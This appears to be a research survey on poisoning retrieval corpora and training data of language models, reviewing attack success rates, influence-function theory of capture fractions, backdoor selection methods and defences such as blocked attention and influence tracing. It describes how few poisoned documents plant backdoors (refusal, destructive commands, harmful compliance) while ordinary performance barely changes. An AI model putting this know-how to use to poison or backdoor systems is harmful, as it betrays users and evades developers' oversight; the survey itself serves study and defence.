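*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured how corrupting more of the retrieved passages affected a small system's answers. The system retrieved three passages per question from a collection of fact-checking evidence, and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered from them. A program altered some of the passages after retrieval by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation, so the results don't depend on whether an attacker could get corrupted passages retrieved.

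The program could not edit every passage because some contain no suitable name or number. Fasolino therefore sorted the runs by how many passages had actually changed. In 418 runs the program found nothing to edit, and these serve as an internal control.

| Passages altered, of three | Runs | Fooled | Repeated the altered content | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0% | 31.3% |
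| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

The fooled rate is the share of runs answered correctly from clean passages in which altering passages made the answer wrong or missing. The last two columns cover all runs. Altering one of the three passages produced a fooled rate of over a third, and altering the second and third each added about 18 percentage points.

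Far fewer answers repeated the false content than lost the true content, which matches the distinction between making a system abandon its answer and capturing the system. With all three passages altered, the model mostly declined to answer, and it repeated altered content less often than with two. However, 57.6% of the answers that repeated the false content also stated that the context was insufficient, so a refusal doesn't show that the model rejected that content.

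The curve is rough because the experiment used only 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for three altered passages runs from 51.5% to 92.0%. The rows also contain different mixes of questions. With nothing altered, the model declined to answer in 31.3% of runs, compared with 12.2% when it answered the full set of questions from clean passages, so the control runs probably include many questions for which retrieval had found little useful material. The edits followed fixed rules and were not optimized to do the most damage, so a capable attacker might do better with any given number of altered passages.

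An earlier version of the study had no real baseline, because a rounding rule made the program target at least one passage even at the setting labelled zero. Fasolino withdrew that baseline and the headline drop in accuracy. Fasolino also withdrew a ranking of the three kinds of edit, because when the program tried to change numbers in all three passages, it succeeded in only 6% of runs.

### One false document among five

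A purpose-made document can do much more than a random edit. Zhang and colleagues added one poisoned text per question to the corpora that Zou and colleagues had used, with 100 questions from each dataset and five retrieved passages. Their texts portray the correct answer as outdated, so the attacker must know what it is. One version follows a template, and in the other a language model has rewritten the template as ordinary prose. For comparison, they also ran Zou and colleagues' method with one text instead of five. These are the success rates on Natural Questions:

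| Generator | One text by Zou and colleagues' method | One template text | One rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58% | 94% | 93% |

On the other two datasets, the new texts succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions. So for most of these questions, the context had a breakdown point of 1/5, the lowest possible, and one corrupted passage was enough to produce the attacker's chosen answer. The rates stayed about the same when the system retrieved 30 passages, where one text makes up 3.3% of the context.

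When Zhang and colleagues added passages that supported the correct answer, the success rate of a single text made by the older method fell from 69% to 14%, while the new texts still succeeded for about 80% of questions, down from 95% to 97%. Enough true passages can outweigh one that only states a false answer, but they have less influence when the false passage also discredits them.

A corrupted passage can weaken the influence of a good one, whereas a bad point can't do this in Ke and Avella Medina's inequality for estimators of location. This is one reason to expect language models to have lower breakdown points than robust estimators on samples of the same size.

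More recent results are also high but more varied. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one corrupted document per question against four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and reported success rates of 86% to 91% on Natural Questions, 74% to 80% on HotpotQA and 61% to 63% on MS-MARCO. No older attack did better in these tests, including that of Zhang and colleagues, who reported 85% or higher on MS-MARCO with other models and another retriever. The corpora in *ToxicRAG* were also very small, with about 120 clean passages for Natural Questions and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, so the corrupted documents had little competition for a place in the context.

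### Counting documents until the answer flips

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of a threshold, though it involves no attacker. The dataset has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, with real web paragraphs on both sides. Naphade recorded each model's answer without documents, then supplied up to ten paragraphs opposing that answer and counted how many it took to flip it.

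Across four models, between 63% and 68% of answers flipped. When an answer flipped, it took an average of 1.27 documents with Llama 3.1 70B and 1.52 with the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Because every flip takes at least one document, at least 73% of Llama's flips must have come with the first. These averages exclude the roughly one-third of answers that never flipped.

An attacker would not need independent sources. When all the opposing documents were paraphrases of a single one, it took more documents to flip an answer (1.67 to 2.24 on average), but more answers eventually flipped (between 70% and 77%).

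The models were much harder to sway when the context started with one document on each side. This supports the prediction from robust statistics that clean evidence in the sample makes an answer harder to change. For Llama 3.1 70B, the balanced start also weakened the effect of paraphrases relative to distinct documents, though some smaller models still responded more strongly to paraphrases.

### Blocking attention between documents

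In an ordinary RAG prompt, attention lets the tokens of each document draw on all the earlier documents. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tested whether this contributes to the damage from corrupted passages. Without changing the model's weights, they changed its attention so that tokens in one document could not draw on any other document, while the question and the answer could still draw on all of them.

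They placed false documents directly in the retrieved set. With Llama 8B on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, the attack success rates were as follows:

| False documents in the context | Ordinary attention | Attention blocked between documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 36% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 17% |
| 2 of 10 | 47% | 24% |
| 2 of 5 | 52% | 39% |
| 3 of 10 | 55% | 43% |

With ordinary attention, the first false document out of ten causes most of the harm, as the first altered passage did in Fasolino's experiment. Blocking cuts the success of a single false document by more than half but helps less against several. It also prevents capture better than it restores correct answers. With two false documents out of five, correct answers fell from 25% to 23%, so the model was mostly giving other wrong answers instead.

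Part of a false document's effect thus depends on links between documents. Dekel and colleagues found that ordinary attention makes the internal representations of genuine documents less likely to yield the correct answer. That can't explain the result of the main single-document test, where the false document came last, because tokens draw only on earlier text and so the false document could not have affected the genuine ones. Blocking those links must have worked there mainly by preventing the false document from drawing on the genuine ones, perhaps because it no longer appeared to continue them. Results were similar with the false document in other positions.

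The change lowered accuracy when there was no attack, though a short round of fine-tuning made up for the loss. It requires control over the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have. Most of the tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

### Tracing an answer back to the context

For a retrieved context, the counterpart of the influence function measures how strongly the answer depends on each piece of the text as it stands. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, use a derivative for this:

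$$\text{Influence}(x_i)=\big\lVert \nabla_{x_i}\log P(y\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\big\rVert_2$$

$x_i$ is the vector for the i-th token, and y is a chosen output, in this case a stock phrase that opens an answer. The value is large if the probability of y changes quickly as $x_i$ changes. Hampel's function instead describes the effect of giving a little weight to a new data point.

The method finds the most influential words in each retrieved document and raises an alarm when the same ones recur across several documents. One setting requires the same phrase in at least four documents, so it would normally miss an attack that uses a single document. Against five poisoned documents per question, it detected about 88% of attacks, with false alarms on 13% of clean contexts. The recurring words usually included the attacker's chosen answer. Honest documents can also agree, and the false alarm rate was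 39% on 17 sets of passages selected for strong agreement.

Removing one document at a time and measuring how much the answer's probability shifts is closer to Hampel's idea. Naphade did this for 200 questions and also asked Llama 3.1 70B which document mattered most. The model named the right one only 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for a random guess among nine documents.

Neither method shows how many documents it would take to flip the answer. If two poisoned documents contain the same claim, removing only one may change almost nothing, even though the two together determine the answer. Statisticians call this masking.

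### Instructions and the model's own knowledge

If a model can answer a question from its training, that can act like an extra clean passage that the attacker can't replace. The model's instructions partly determine how much it counts. Fasolino's system was instructed to answer only from the context, and it declined to answer in all 147 runs when given three true passages on unrelated subjects. With no context and permission to use its own knowledge, the same model answered 83.7% correctly, compared with 77.6% from clean retrieved passages. The six-point gap is inexact because the two conditions necessarily used different instructions. Still, the model could answer most of the questions without retrieval, and the instruction prevented it from doing so, so what it had learned in training didn't counter the altered passages.

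A model with firm knowledge can be hard to persuade when its instructions let it disagree with retrieved documents. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reconsidered 746 medical exam questions that had received a unanimous answer. Retrieved documents supporting a different answer overturned 4.2% of the correct answers and 14.0% of the wrong ones. Asking the model to play devil's advocate without any documents overturned none. The retrieved documents came from an ordinary search, and fabricated ones might have been more persuasive.

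In *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had models draft an answer from their training alone before reading the retrieved passages. This made the models' performance more stable but limited how much they gained from retrieval. A system that relies more on its training is harder to mislead or correct with retrieved passages. All eleven models scored above 80% on each measure of robustness, but the tests used ordinary Wikipedia passages. A model that handles ordinary retrieval noise well can still fail against a document written to deceive it.

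Model size has no reliable effect on how much documents shift a model's answers. Naphade's fit across ten models suggests that the shift is about a third smaller at 70 billion parameters than at 1 billion, but individual models vary widely around the fitted line. Cao and colleagues found no consistent trend.

### Newer models and research agents

Many of the figures above come from small models or models released in 2024 or earlier. Tests of newer models mostly involve agents that run their own searches, and a single document also had large effects in these tests.

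In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built collections of articles about invented people and events, so that no model could know the answers in advance. Each search returned ten results. In the attack condition, one false article appeared at the top of the first search, while several genuine articles supported the truth. GPT-5, the most accurate model in both conditions, fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, a relative drop of 72%. OpenAI's o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%, and GPT-4o from 27.2% to 3.8%. GPT-5 made 6.6 tool calls per question under attack, compared with 6.5 normally, although it could have made many more. In a small comparison, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

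*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) tested agents that search at length and write reports. The agents combined two open frameworks with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro) and were given 100 research tasks. No report adopted the false conclusion without misleading documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Two to five documents raised the average only to between 58% and 61%. Google's Gemini Deep Research took three documents to reach a similar rate, rising from 27% with one to 54% with three before levelling off. The models' general capability did not predict their resistance.

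A set of misleading documents succeeded in 40.5% of reports when it arrived before the research, 44.2% when it arrived during the research, and 85.5% when it arrived just before the agent wrote its conclusions. After the last search, no new result can displace or contradict the false documents. *SafeSearch* (2025) found that the search round in which an unreliable website appears matters little, which fits the small gap between 40.5% and 44.2%.

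Evidence on other 2026 models is thin. In *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), attacks through poisoned documents or knowledge stores succeeded in four of five cases against GPT-5.5, three of five against Gemini 3 Flash and two of five against Claude Opus 4.6. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected poisoned data placed directly in the prompt while the newer Sonnet 4.6 accepted it, but the comparison had a sample size of only five. None of these tests includes the strongest models of late 2026.

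Zhu and colleagues also instructed one of the frameworks to treat retrieved claims as unverified until it had found independent support. Adoption of the false conclusion fell from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 37–57%. The models could recognise the documents as misleading. All five models used as checkers, including the three that powered the agents, had classified every document as false when asked to verify it with a search.

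## What do influence functions predict about poisoned training data?

Influence functions estimate, from the clean model alone, how a small share of poisoned training data would change the model. This gives a prediction of the contaminated fraction of the training set at which an answer flips. Measuring that fraction directly takes a new training run for each test, whereas testing how many bad passages change a RAG system's answer takes only one more model call per test.

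### How far poison moves the weights

Let $L_P(\theta)$ be the average loss on the clean data and $L_Q(\theta)$ the average loss on the poisoned examples. When poison makes up a share ε of the training set, training minimizes

$$L_\varepsilon(\theta) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_P(\theta) + \varepsilon\,L_Q(\theta).$$

The gradient ∇L lists the slope of a loss with respect to each weight. At a minimum every slope is zero, so training on clean data alone ends at weights $\theta_0$ where $\nabla L_P(\theta_0)=0$. Training on the mixture ends at different weights $\theta_\varepsilon$, where the two gradients cancel:

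$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\nabla L_P(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla L_Q(\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Write δ for the shift $\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0$. Close to $\theta_0$, the clean gradient is approximately Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Putting this into the equation and dropping products of small quantities leaves

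$$H\delta + \varepsilon g = 0, \qquad g = \nabla L_Q(\theta_0) - \nabla L_P(\theta_0),$$

and therefore

$$\delta = -\varepsilon H^{-1} g .$$

The clean gradient is zero at $\theta_0$, so g is the gradient of the poison loss. The poison pushes the weights along −g, and the inverse Hessian determines how far they go. The weights move until the clean data balances the push, which takes only a small movement where the clean loss curves sharply but a long one where it is nearly flat.

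This is the same influence function as before, as the example of the mean shows. For a single parameter θ with loss ½(z − θ)², the Hessian is 1, the clean optimum is the mean μ, and a poisoned point at x has gradient μ − x. The formula then gives a shift of ε(x − μ), which is ε times the influence function of the mean.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the formula into modern machine learning, mainly to find the training examples responsible for a prediction. They also used it to poison training data. In one experiment, they retrained only the last layer of an image classifier on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. For each test picture the classifier had got right, they computed a barely visible change to one training picture, and in 57% of cases that change reversed the classifier's answer.

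### The predicted capture fraction

Attackers care about outputs rather than weights. Let f(θ) measure how strongly the model favours the attacker's output on a query, for example the log of that output's probability minus the log of the probability of the model's own answer. The margin M is how far f must rise before the attacker's output wins. For a small shift in the weights,

$$f(\theta_\varepsilon)-f(\theta_0) \approx \nabla f\cdot\delta = -\varepsilon\,\nabla f\cdot H^{-1}g .$$

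If the poison pushes f upwards, f reaches the threshold at

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{M}{\lvert \nabla f\cdot H^{-1}g\rvert}.$$

The denominator is the influence of the poison on f. Suppose the margin is 2, so the model's own answer is about 7.4 times as probable as the attacker's. With an influence of 2,000, the predicted capture fraction is 2/2,000, or 0.1% of the training set. In a set of a million examples, that is 1,000 poisoned ones, each of which moves f by 0.002. The formula predicts a fraction, so with the same margin and influence, a training set of ten million would require 10,000 poisoned examples.

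This is a linear estimate of a threshold breakdown point for one kind of poison, and an attacker who finds poison with more influence needs less of it.

Economists and statisticians use the same arithmetic to study deletions. Tamara Broderick, Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager, in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), estimate each data point's influence on a conclusion, rank the points, and add up the largest influences until the total would reverse the conclusion. Their metric is the fraction of the dataset that those points make up. In a study of microcredit covering 16,560 households in Mexico, dropping one household changed the sign of the estimated effect.

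An influence function's linear estimate of the effect of poisoning can be too low or too high. For the median, it is well below the actual shift at high contamination, which makes the attack look harder than it is. For language models, it can also be too high, because further copies of a poisoned example tend to add less than the first ones did. Under the usual training loss, the gradient that raises the score of the example's target token has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model already gives that token, so it falls from 0.99 at a probability of 1% to 0.1 at 90%.

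### Why capture can come before visible damage

A developer might hope to notice poisoning because the model gets worse at ordinary text. Let R(θ) be the loss on held-out clean data and G its Hessian. The effect of the shift δ on R is

$$R(\theta_0+\delta)-R(\theta_0) \approx \nabla R\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}G\,\delta .$$

If $\theta_0$ is the best point for clean data, ∇R is zero there and the first term disappears. Substituting the formula for δ gives

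$$R(\theta_\varepsilon)-R(\theta_0) \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\; g^{\top}H^{-1}G\,H^{-1}g .$$

The clean loss rises with the square of ε. The attacker's target f moves in proportion to ε, because clean training did not minimize or maximize f, so the gradient of f at $\theta_0$ is generally not zero.

A model with one weight is enough to compare the two. If the clean loss has a curvature of 0.0005, the poison gradient is −1, and f is the weight itself, the influence is 1/0.0005, or 2,000, as in the example above.

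| Poisoned share of the training set | Rise in f (capture needs 2) | Rise in clean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.00001 |
| 0.05% | 1.0 | 0.00025 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.2% | 4.0 | 0.004 |

At the point of capture, the clean loss has risen by 0.001. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it has risen by about 0.1%, which a developer could easily overlook.

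In this model, the damage to ordinary performance at capture is half the curvature times M², regardless of how strongly the poisoned data pushes on the weights. The damage is smallest when f depends on directions in which the clean loss is flat. A backdoor should fit this description well, because if clean text never contains the trigger, weight changes that affect only triggered inputs don't change the loss on clean text.

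*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves the squared law under three conditions. The losses must be smooth enough for a power series to describe them, the clean loss must curve upwards in every direction at its optimum, and that point must also minimize the loss on the evaluation data. Real training runs stop before they reach a minimum, and the minimum of the training loss is not exactly the minimum of the evaluation loss. Either gap adds a term proportional to ε to the clean damage, so the damage at small ε may be larger than the squared law predicts, though it is still small if the gap is small.

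### Clean damage in pretraining runs

Halder and colleagues also measured clean damage directly. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text, following the design of OLMo, a family of open language models. They poisoned the training data with chats in which a fixed trigger preceded either random characters or French text. For each poisoned model, they trained a clean one with the same architecture, amount of data and schedule, and compared the two on clean text. They did not measure whether the trigger worked.

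The relative increase in perplexity approximately followed a power law, $\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^a$, but the exponent $a$ was not 2 or any other whole number. It began near 1, then fell during training in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones.

Extrapolations to small doses depend on the exponent. If the poisoned share drops from 1% to 0.1%, the damage becomes 100 times smaller with an exponent of 2, about 32 times smaller with an exponent of 1.5, and 10 times smaller with an exponent of 1. With a lower exponent, a small dose of poison therefore reduces clean performance more than the squared law suggests.

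Smooth losses with a well-behaved minimum allow only whole-number powers, so the explanation has to lie elsewhere. Halder and colleagues propose heavy tails. Suppose rare, extreme examples carry part of what the model should learn, and the learner limits the effect of anything above a level τ. Raising τ preserves more of the clean signal, so the error from truncation shrinks like $\tau^{-\beta}$. It also lets the poison pull harder, so the error from poison grows like $\varepsilon\tau^{\gamma}$. The two are of equal size when τ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{-1/(\beta+\gamma)}$, and since clean damage is the square of the error, it scales as

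$$\varepsilon^{\,2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)} .$$

The exponent lies between 0 and 2 and need not be whole. It approaches 2 as β grows, which corresponds to lighter tails.

They work this out exactly for a simplified regression in which the chance that an example is more extreme than t falls as $t^{-q}$. With many examples per parameter, the damage at the best choice of τ scales as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$. With a fixed ratio of parameters to examples, it scales as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ as ε goes to zero. For q = 2 the exponents are 1 and 0.5, and in simulations, the measured exponent moved from one value to the other as the ratio changed.

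When data are plentiful, every parameter receives both clean and poisoned examples, and the clean ones dilute the poison. Each parameter moves by about ετ, which contributes $(\varepsilon\tau)^2$ to the damage. When data are scarce, most parameters receive no poison. Those that do have few clean examples to offset it, so each moves by about τ. The share of such parameters is proportional to ε, so they contribute $\varepsilon\tau^2$. At small ε, the model with scarce data is more fragile except with the heaviest tails (q above about 1.24).

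Applying this to language models takes further assumptions. Halder and colleagues treat the length of training as the truncation level, because a model trained for a limited time learns the sharply curved directions but does not finish learning the flat ones. Poison accumulates in those flat directions as training continues. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found evidence that the curvatures have the required heavy tail towards zero.

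The evidence for this part of the theory is suggestive at best. At any fixed training length, its formula contains only terms in ε and ε². The fractional power appears when training length grows in a particular way as ε shrinks, and Halder and colleagues assume that their runs were close to that length. Over a limited range of ε, the sum of a linear and a squared term can also look like a power between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis, and they tested poisoned shares above the range researchers usually study for targeted attacks.

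The basic asymmetry in the theory still holds. For a fixed training length, the weights and f both shift in proportion to ε. If the damage to clean performance also has a linear term, capture comes first only when the influence on f is large compared with that term.

### How accurate influence estimates have been

The predicted capture fraction is useful only if the influence estimate in its denominator is accurate. Researchers usually test influence estimates by removing some training data, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in its predictions with the estimated change. As long as the change is small, adding poisoned data is the same operation as removing data, with the sign reversed.

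Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, removed whole groups of training examples. Across many kinds of groups and several real datasets, the estimated effects correlated well with the actual ones, even when the estimates were far off in size. They also show theoretically that this correlation need not hold in general.

Influence estimates that correlate well with the true values are good enough for choosing which examples to poison, since that choice depends only on how the examples rank. Calculating ε* also requires the size of the estimates to be accurate. If the estimated influence is three times too large, the predicted capture fraction is three times too small.

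Koh and Liang's formula assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian there can be inverted. Neither is true of a deep network, and the Hessian is far too large to store, so practical methods approximate it. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2021), by Basu, Pope and Feizi, reported that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

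In neural networks, standard influence estimates don't match the effect of retraining without an example. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) offers the explanation that they come closer to estimating how the finished model would change if one removed the example's contribution while keeping the weights and predictions close to what they were. That can still help someone find mislabelled data, but an attacker whose poison is present from the start of training needs to know its effect on the whole run.

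Despite these problems, *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied the formula to text models. It used a score to estimate whether removing a training example would lower or raise the model's confidence in a prediction.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

One can also compute influence without the Hessian. Each training example gets a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss, where 1 means the example is present and 0 means it is absent. The final model, and therefore f, depends on these weights. The exact influence of example i on this run is the derivative $\partial f/\partial w_i$ with all weights at 1. Training is a sequence of small updates, so a computer can find this derivative by applying the chain rule backwards through them.

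In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) made it practical to predict how removing training data changes the loss of a medium-sized model. They tested the method by retraining a model many times, each time without a random 1% of the data but with the same random choices in training, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. A rank correlation of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models correctly by loss.

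| Model and task | Exact influence | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained to classify images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | 0.97 | about 0 |

The predictions were also right in absolute size, which ε* requires. So a trained network can respond almost linearly to small changes in its fine-tuning set, and the earlier failures came largely from poor approximations of the influence. The predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed larger shares of the data, up to 20%, as expected from a linear approximation.

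These tests are less demanding than an attack. The effects of examples in a random 1% of ordinary data partly cancel, while poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction and may look unlike anything else in the training set. A direct test of ε* would add increasing amounts of poison and check whether the output flips at the fraction the formula predicts.

The method also requires a backward pass through training for every query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as the training run itself. An attacker or defender who only wants the average effect over many queries needs just one pass, because they can differentiate the average directly. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, estimate the influences on each query separately with fewer passes. They measure well-chosen combinations of queries and reconstruct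 the individual influences from the results. They tested this on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

Influence is harder to estimate for pretraining from scratch than for fine-tuning. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and arithmetic, then attributed the loss on held-out arithmetic problems to blocks of training text. Over a full run of the smaller model, the quantity the method carries backwards through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about $10^{53}$, too large for the computer's number format, and 44.7% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their correlation with the results of actual retraining was 0.17 to 0.22, no better than chance in tests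 this small.

The method worked again over short stretches of training. In four 100-step windows with the larger model, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. With the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when a window was extended to 400 steps, although the batches also became smaller. An exact derivative can therefore still fail to predict the effect of removing data if training is so sensitive that a linear approximation holds only for very small changes.

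Lee and colleagues also compared runs that differed in their random seed, batch size or optimizer. The rankings of individual blocks were almost unrelated between runs, with correlations of at most 0.09, but the kinds of text that mattered stayed the same. Worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and similarly overrepresented among the most harmful 5%. This suggests that an attacker who can't control the details of someone else's pretraining run may gain more from choosing the type of poisoned text than from choosing individual texts.

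### Choosing which examples to poison

If influence varies between examples, an attacker can do better than pick them at random. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on small datasets. The researchers tested three backdoors, which made the model refuse harmless requests, output a destructive command, or agree to harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. For each backdoor, they kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, and varied only which poisoned examples they took from a pool of 800 or 900. The success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

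In their smaller tests, 2% to 5% of the training set was poisoned, with 4 poisoned examples to 200 clean ones for refusal, 5 to 100 for the command, and 2 to 100 for compliance. The influence-based method in the table is the strongest they tried. It ranks sets by the sum of their examples' estimated influences, along with a measure of similarity to triggered prompts. The attacker then fine-tunes a model on each top-ranked set and keeps the best.

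| How the attacker chose the set | Trial runs | Refusal | Command | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random (average) | – | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| By estimated influence | 10 | 42% | 47% | 31% |
| By estimated influence | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| Best of many random sets | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| By a learned predictor of whole sets | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% |

With only ten trial runs, estimated influence raised the success rate of the refusal backdoor from 4% to 42%, but it barely improved on the random average for the other two backdoors. With 1,500 trial runs, it did no better on average than trying random sets. The learned predictor, a small language model that Muhamed and colleagues trained on the results of earlier trials, did much better than either. With every method, the backdoor behaviour appeared on less than 5% of untriggered inputs, which fits the expectation that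 the targeted behaviour can change a lot while ordinary behaviour hardly changes.

Because the number of examples was fixed, these rates don't directly show how many fewer examples an attacker needs when choosing them, but one experiment gives an indication. Muhamed and colleagues built a refusal set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most, and its success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Three chosen examples did far better than an average random set of four, which had a 4% success rate. The steep rise also looks like a threshold, which would be expected if a continuous quantity moves steadily and the output changes only when that quantity crosses the margin.

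Influence scores fall short partly because they assume that effects add up. Muhamed and colleagues split the success of a set S into separate contributions:

$$R(S) = R_0 + \sum_{i\in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S} b_{ij} + \text{terms for larger groups}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate without any poison, $a_i$ is what example i adds by itself, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having i and j together. A negative $b_{ij}$ means that the two examples are redundant, and a positive one means that they reinforce each other. Influence scores estimate only the $a_i$. In the refusal test, the four individually best examples achieved 49%, compared with 76% for the set built step by step. Four copies of the best example achieved 0%. Even an exact method such as Ilyas and Engstrom's would not solve this problem, because it improves the estimates of individual effects but ignores the interactions.

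Searching more candidates for high scores can weaken an attack. In a test with a much smaller model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool of candidates from 900 to 50,000. The highest predicted influence rose, but the success rate of the selected sets fell from 36% to 16%. A larger pool contains more examples whose influence the method overestimates, and picking the highest scores favors those examples. The learned predictor improved from 60% to 68% with the larger pool, probably because each round of trials corrected its mistakes.

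The hundreds of trial runs need not use the victim's full setup. A predictor trained on small tests also selected poisoned sets for larger tests, which had 5 or 9 poisoned examples among roughly 900 to 1,000. Its sets succeeded 80%, 69% and 58% of the time for the three backdoors, compared with 20%, 29% and 34% for random sets. The method also doesn't need the model's weights. Through a commercial fine-tuning service, the researchers planted the refusal backdoor in Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, using two poisoned examples and 200 clean ones. After 200 trial runs, the selected pair succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for an average random pair.

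The advantage shrinks when the attacker has to guess which model the victim will train. Sets chosen for Llama 3 beat the best of ten random sets on six of nine other models for refusal and compliance, but on only four of nine for the command.

The amount of clean data matters too. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the clean data but kept the same poisoned examples, the attack's success rate fell to 0% under training that used the whole dataset at every step. This is consistent with the linear formula, since halving the poisoned share halves the shift in f and can leave it short of the margin. But when they trained on the same data in small random batches, as developers normally do, some runs still reached success rates of up to 71%.

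## How many poisoned examples has it taken to capture trained models?

In the largest experiments so far, the number of poisoned examples needed for capture hardly changed as the training set grew. Under the linear formula for ε*, it would have grown in proportion to the training set.

### 250 documents at every model size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a given amount of computing power. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text, for a total of eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned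 documents at random positions in the training data, and they trained each setup with three random seeds.

Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. Few attackers would want this behaviour for its own sake, but researchers can measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests can be measured only after the model has learned to refuse them.

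To test for the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Random text has a very high perplexity. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably degraded by that point.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training, but it failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training set for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Poisoning 0.0035% of the larger training set would have taken about 5,400 documents.

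The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in all the models, especially with 500 poisoned documents. Halfway through training, each model had trained on about half of its poisoned documents, but the largest had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

The larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned examples. Runs that kept model size fixed but used half or twice the usual amount of text separate the two effects, and their results barely differed. The evidence that size alone doesn't explain the constant count therefore covers a fourfold range of clean pretraining data, much less than the range across all the models. Developers usually increase model size and data together, so the combined result is more relevant to an attacker.

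The threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents for this particular behaviour and design of document, and a better design might need fewer.

### Switching from English to German

Producing gibberish only requires a model to stop writing sensibly, so Souly and colleagues also trained a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. They used the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an open model family with published checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from throughout training. They continued pretraining from the halfway checkpoint for 300 steps, varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, models had similar attack success rates regardless of the poisoned share.

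The researchers also poisoned checkpoints from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from halfway and from just before the end. They trained each one on batches containing only poisoned examples, with the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The attack reached a high success rate on every checkpoint after four batches, so seeing about four times as much clean text as the first checkpoint did not protect the last one.

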